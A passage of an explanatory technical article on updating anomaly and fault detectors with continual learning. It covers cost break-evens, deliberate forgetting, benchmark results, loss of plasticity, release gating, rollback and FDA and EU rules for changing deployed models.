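The cost difference between the two versions grows by about $100 per 10,000 items for each percentage point that the share of old traffic moves away from the break-even. At 74% old traffic the choice hardly matters, but at 60% the plastic version saves about $1,500 per 10,000 items. If testing and releasing it costs $15,000, it pays for itself at that share after about 100,000 items. If a new product takes over and old traffic falls steadily from 90% to 50% over a year, the best time to switch is after four and a half months, when the share reaches the break-even.

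The break-even would still be 75% if a missed defect cost $20,000, because the plastic version's lead on new data is three times the stable version's lead on old data for both false alarms (9 points against 3) and misses (15 against 5). For most pairs of detectors, the two ratios differ, so the break-even depends on what each error costs. If the plastic version missed 20% of old defects instead of 10%, for example, the break-even would be 62% with misses at $2,000 and 52% with misses at $20,000.

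Engineers can make the same comparison from published precision and recall, the share of faults that a detector finds. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives the cost per faulty stretch of sensor readings, in units of the cost of missing one, as

C(κ) = κR(1 − P)/P + (1 − R)

where P is precision, R is recall and κ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In that study, a detector called ADANN was cheaper than one called DANN only if κ was above 0.34. On the production line above, κ is 5/2,000, or 0.0025, so DANN would be the cheaper choice. The formula ignores how early the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms about one fault cost extra. It also needs the precision at the factory's own defect rate.

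A system that always used the stable version for old items and the plastic version for new ones would cost $1,499.50 per 10,000 items at any mix. At the break-even mix, where a single version costs about $3,373, it would save $1,874. This saving is the financial reason to use the modular approach, but it depends on the system being able to tell old items from new ones.

### Forgetting on purpose

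Once the factory stops making bottles, w is zero and what the detector learned about them can only make it worse. In the two-Gaussian example, the two-component mixture accepts every reading from −3 to 7. A reading of 0 can now only come from a faulty cable, but the mixture accepts it as a normal bottle. The detector that forgot the old data accepts only readings from 1 to 7, so it flags the fault.

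An engineer should also remove an old distribution when it no longer counts as normal. For example, if an office bans an insecure network protocol it used daily last year, the intrusion detector now has to flag that protocol. Similarly, after technicians restored power to the dead section of the CMS calorimeter, a lack of readings from that section became a sign of a fault.

Conditions that may return are harder to judge. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* describes a facility in the United States that accelerates different kinds of ion for different experiments, so a model may have to handle old settings again after a long gap. Comparing costs can help here too. If keeping bottles raises the share of missed cable defects from 5% to 6%, it costs $200 for every 10,000 cables, or $20,000 for a million. The engineer can compare that with the cost of relearning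 bottles, multiplied by the chance that they come back.

In a modular system, the engineer can disable the bottle module, keep a copy and put it back if necessary. With generative replay, the engineer can leave bottles out of the replayed data so that the model gradually forgets them, but because the network is shared, the only clean way to restore them is to return to an older version.

Letting a model gradually forget data isn't enough if the law requires deletion. Palit and colleagues' Transformer recovered facts it had seemed to forget, and an archived copy of the old detector still contains whatever it memorised.

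### Forty-eight kinds of attack

Real update methods differ in stability and plasticity much as the two versions in the example do. In *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on simulated networks of small wireless devices that relay messages for one another. The simulations covered four attacks. One attracts traffic by advertising a false short route, then drops that traffic. The others flood the network with requests, steer neighbours onto bad routes, or trigger needless repairs. Each attack had three variants, and each variant was simulated at four network sizes, giving 48 domains, each used as a task.

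Each device reported seven numbers every minute, mostly counts of routing messages. The model received the average and standard deviation of each number across the network. It was an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. It was trained on examples labelled as normal or under attack, which makes it a classifier rather than a model of normal data.

The study's stability score is backward transfer averaged over the whole sequence, rather than measured only at the end. A score of 0 means no forgetting. Its plasticity score is the average rise in a task's result when the model trains on that task. The ranges below cover four task orders, and the last column averages the final F1 scores for the four attacks.

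| Method | Stability | Plasticity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | −0.38 to −0.31 | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Replay of stored data | −0.11 | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Generative replay | −0.35 to −0.28 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.52 |
| EWC | −0.28 to −0.15 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Synaptic intelligence | −0.09 to −0.06 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Distillation on new data | −0.26 to −0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.50 |

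Stored replay was clearly the best, but it requires the old data. Among the rehearsal-free methods, synaptic intelligence forgot least and also learned least. Banerjee and colleagues call it a well-rounded alternative in their conclusion, though they warn that it is poorly suited to fast-changing attacks. The warning fits the results better, since synaptic intelligence's average F1 was only 0.05 above that of naive fine-tuning.

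Generative replay forgot almost as much as naive fine-tuning, and its final performance was slightly worse. Banerjee and colleagues think the generator failed to capture how real traffic develops over time, so the replayed data mostly added noise. EWC took about five times as long to train as the fastest method because it recomputed its importance values for every task.

The plasticity score can be misleading because it measures improvement from just before training on a task. A model that already handles the task well has little to gain, while one that has forgotten related tasks has more to regain. Naive fine-tuning had its highest plasticity score (0.40) and its worst stability score (−0.38) in the same task order.

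That order began with the tasks that were least informative about the others and ended with the most informative ones. In the reverse order, naive fine-tuning had a plasticity of only 0.13, probably because the early tasks had already prepared the model for the later ones. With tasks in random order, EWC led to less forgetting than distillation (−0.15 versus −0.22), but when the least informative tasks came first, distillation led to less forgetting than EWC (−0.10 versus −0.17). Stored replay was the only method that the order did not affect.

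Operators can't choose the order in which attacks arrive, so a method that performs best in one order may be a poor choice. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial image inspection, also found that performance depended on both the structure of the task stream and the detector.

*Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) tested continual updates on 95 energy entities, using an autoencoder to represent the inputs. Here too, replaying stored samples worked better than weight penalties based on Fisher information, preserving both the autoencoder's reconstruction and its internal features. The settings that forecast power best did not always preserve the autoencoder best, so an engineer who needs both should measure them separately.

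### Maintenance at Bosch

The network attacks were simulated, but *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. During that time, 25 product configurations entered production, and the earlier ones often stayed in use. The models therefore had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on the old ones. Bosch's machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often impractical.

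These models predict maintenance needs and are not generative, so they can't produce their own replay data or flag an input simply because it is unusual.

The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work well if the predictions are somewhat wrong. It compared this combination with fine-tuning, online learning, methods that adapt a model to a new domain, and a separate model for each configuration. Compared with these alternatives, continual learning gave better predictions and lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40%. Part of that reduction may come from the optimisation rather than from reduced forgetting.

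Separate models did worse here, but separate detectors did very well in Chae and colleagues' tests on product photographs. This may be because a single configuration has few failures to learn from, so its model benefits from data on the others. Photographs of normal bottles are much easier to collect.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a separate Bosch study, presents ReCL, a method that recovers old training data from the network itself. Gradient descent tends to push a classifier towards weights that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. Those weights depend in a known way on the training examples closest to the boundary, so ReCL can search for inputs that would explain them. It then mixes these reconstructions with the new data.

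Janetzky and colleagues report large gains with ReCL on public image collections, a public industrial dataset and data from a precision-machining process at Bosch. ReCL needs no stored examples, but Smith and colleagues' strictest definition of rehearsal-free would exclude it because it reconstructs old inputs. It also relies on a boundary between classes, which an autoencoder trained only on normal data doesn't have. Successful reconstruction would be a problem for a company that had to delete its records, since it would mean that the weights still contain some of them.

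Commercial tools are starting to offer similar updates. In June 2026 MVTec Software, the company behind the MVTec AD benchmark, announced a continual-learning feature for changing production environments, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

### Networks that stop learning

A detector can fail to learn a new product because a strong penalty holds its weights in place. But even a network with no such penalty can become worse at learning new things after long training. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it is distinct from forgetting.

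In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that ordinary deep networks trained on a very long series of tasks gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

The problem also affects language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained Transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. In each cycle, the models trained on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of fresh text per language, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and recorded how quickly its loss fell.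 They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

The two smallest models learned Vietnamese more slowly from the second cycle onwards. A model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens. Larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster because the other languages had helped them, but they too eventually declined. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline when the mix of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes are not necessary to cause it.

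They reset the optimiser's stored information before every task, so the decline came from damage to the weights, not from stale optimiser information. They found several changes that accompanied the decline, including growing weights and inactive units, but no single cause.

*FIRE* (2026) lists similar warning signs: inactive units, shifts in the inputs to units, growing weights and features that vary in fewer directions. A factory detector usually trains for far less time than these language models, which makes the problem less urgent, but it is often smaller too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity was less of a problem when the data changed gradually, and that introducing an abrupt change in small steps could reduce the loss.

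The surest remedy is to restart from random weights. A milder one, shrink-and-perturb, multiplies every weight by a number below one and adds a little random noise. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) used it for a network whose training data kept growing, because restarting each time data was added would waste earlier training.

These remedies are harder to use without old data, because shrinking or resetting weights also damages what the network has learned. With generative replay, the engineer can instead train a fresh detector on new photographs and generated pictures of the old products, while keeping the old detector in service. A modular system can start each new part from random or pretrained weights, so long training on earlier products doesn't affect the new part.

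An engineer can detect the problem early by copying Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' design on a small scale. After each update, the engineer trains a copy of the detector for a fixed number of steps on the same photographs of a product that is otherwise left out of training. If the copies learn more slowly with each update, the next update should start from fresh weights.

### Tests before release

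A release test should compare the new version with the one in service, because ordinary measures of forgetting can miss some of the damage. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the planning software of self-driving cars, one planner's final score for simulated driving was 0.135 below the original version's, yet its backward transfer on that score was −0.007, which suggested almost no forgetting. Backward transfer counts only the changes that occur after the planner finishes learning each group of scenarios, and nearly all of the loss had occurred by then.

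Averages can also hide many changed decisions. On average, an update to that planner reversed the outcome in 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning, while the overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Similarly, two detectors could each raise false alarms on 1% of bottles but flag entirely different bottles. Tests should therefore count the items that only one of the two versions handles correctly.

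Another problem is that repeated testing eventually lets a bad version through. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a procedure that limits this risk over any number of updates. The procedure freezes each proposed version and tests it on newly simulated data that contain no real effect. The probability of ever releasing a version whose false positive rate on such data exceeds a limit α′ is then at most δ, however the developers or the AI came up with the updates.

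The overall false positive rate, allowing for the chance of a bad release, is at most

α′ + δ(1 − α′)

With α′ at 4% and δ at 1%, this is 4.96%. A simple way to get such a lifetime guarantee is to allow the first test an error probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Later tests then need more data.

The AI systems in that study analyse drug trials and product experiments, but the same idea could limit an anomaly detector's false alarms, though not its missed defects. The guarantee covers only the simulated conditions.

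A gate without such a guarantee is usually still better than no gate. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tested a system that learns definitions for answering questions about company databases, without changing the model's weights. Its gate is an automatic judge that decides which proposed definitions the system may use. Without the judge, accuracy on new questions fell from 36.3% to 19.9%, and the system answered fewer of the earlier questions correctly.

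### Running both versions

In parallel running, both versions inspect the same items, but only the old version's alarms take effect. People check the items on which the two disagree. This quickly gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, since 1,000 normal items are enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 4%. The miss rate takes much longer to estimate because defects are rare. In 100,000 items there are about 100 defects, so a detector with a 5% miss rate misses about five and one with a 10% miss rate about ten, and chance changes such counts by two or three. Parallel running never reveals a defect that both versions miss, unless someone inspects a random sample of accepted items or puts known defective ones on the line.

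If the results are good, the new version can take over a small part of the line, and then more. The engineer should write down the stopping rule beforehand. Suppose the new version should flag 1% of normal items. A reasonable rule is to stop if it flags 20 or more of the first 1,000. A version that meets its target breaks this rule by chance about 0.3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 4% almost always breaks it. But if the engineer repeats the check 100 times, a good version has more than a one in four chance of at least one needless stop. Old and new products need separate rules because their expected rates may differ.

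An update that changes its own alarm threshold needs a rule for missed failures as well as false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm when a robot is likely to fail its task. When the program updated the threshold only after successful attempts, the monitor flagged 94% of failing attempts and 8.2% of successful ones. When it updated after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement. The failed attempts probably raised the threshold, much as contaminated data can train a detector to accept faults.

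Close monitoring matters most just after a change. The monitor's false alarm rate was 10% to 12% in the first 20 attempts after each change, compared with 9% to 10% later. It rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of drift occurred together.

What happens after a stop depends on the process. A factory can switch the detector off only if people or another machine can inspect the items in the meantime.

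The usual alternative is rollback, which returns the previous version to service. Besides the old weights, the engineer needs to restore the old threshold, score statistics, image processing and, in a modular system, the data used to select a module. *KAPPS* (2026), a design for factories that keep learning, goes further by requiring that operators be able to reconstruct past configurations of the whole factory, so they can retest models under those conditions.

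Rollback is not always safe either. If the line in the cost example has switched entirely to the new product, going back to the stable version costs $8,995 per 10,000 items, which may be more than a faulty update would cost. In that case, recalibrating the old version for the new product or sending more items to human inspectors may be better than restoring last year's settings unchanged.

A system that keeps updating can accumulate errors, so *InCLAD* recommends auditing it regularly on recent production data after release, having people check the results, and reporting failures clearly.

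### Updating a regulated product

Every update also raises doubts about earlier approvals. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released language model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all for one exact set of weights. It treats losing these as a bigger drawback of updating than the computing time, and proposes a form of training that leaves the released file unchanged. But tests describe a model's behaviour, which changes when the model learns something new even if the file doesn't, so at least some of the tests need repeating.

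Regulators can instead approve certain changes in advance. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Other changes generally need a new application if they could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

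The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things in a plan:

- **A description of the changes**, for example retraining on images from a new model of scanner.
- **A protocol** for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- **An assessment** of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect each other.

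The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A plan may cover automatic updates and versions adapted to a single hospital, but a plan that lets the model learn from whatever data arrive would be too vague. If the device detects abnormal scans, the protocol could require every update to pass the same sealed tests on old and new scanners. Somebody would then have to keep those tests for as long as the plan is in use.

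The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices and some safety components, but usually not a camera that checks bottles for scratches. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of compliance with the Act. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the first assessment.

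The Act also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. A detector that trains only on items it has accepted creates this kind of loop, and a generator that learns from its own pictures may do the same. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so a manufacturer has to check which date applies to its product.
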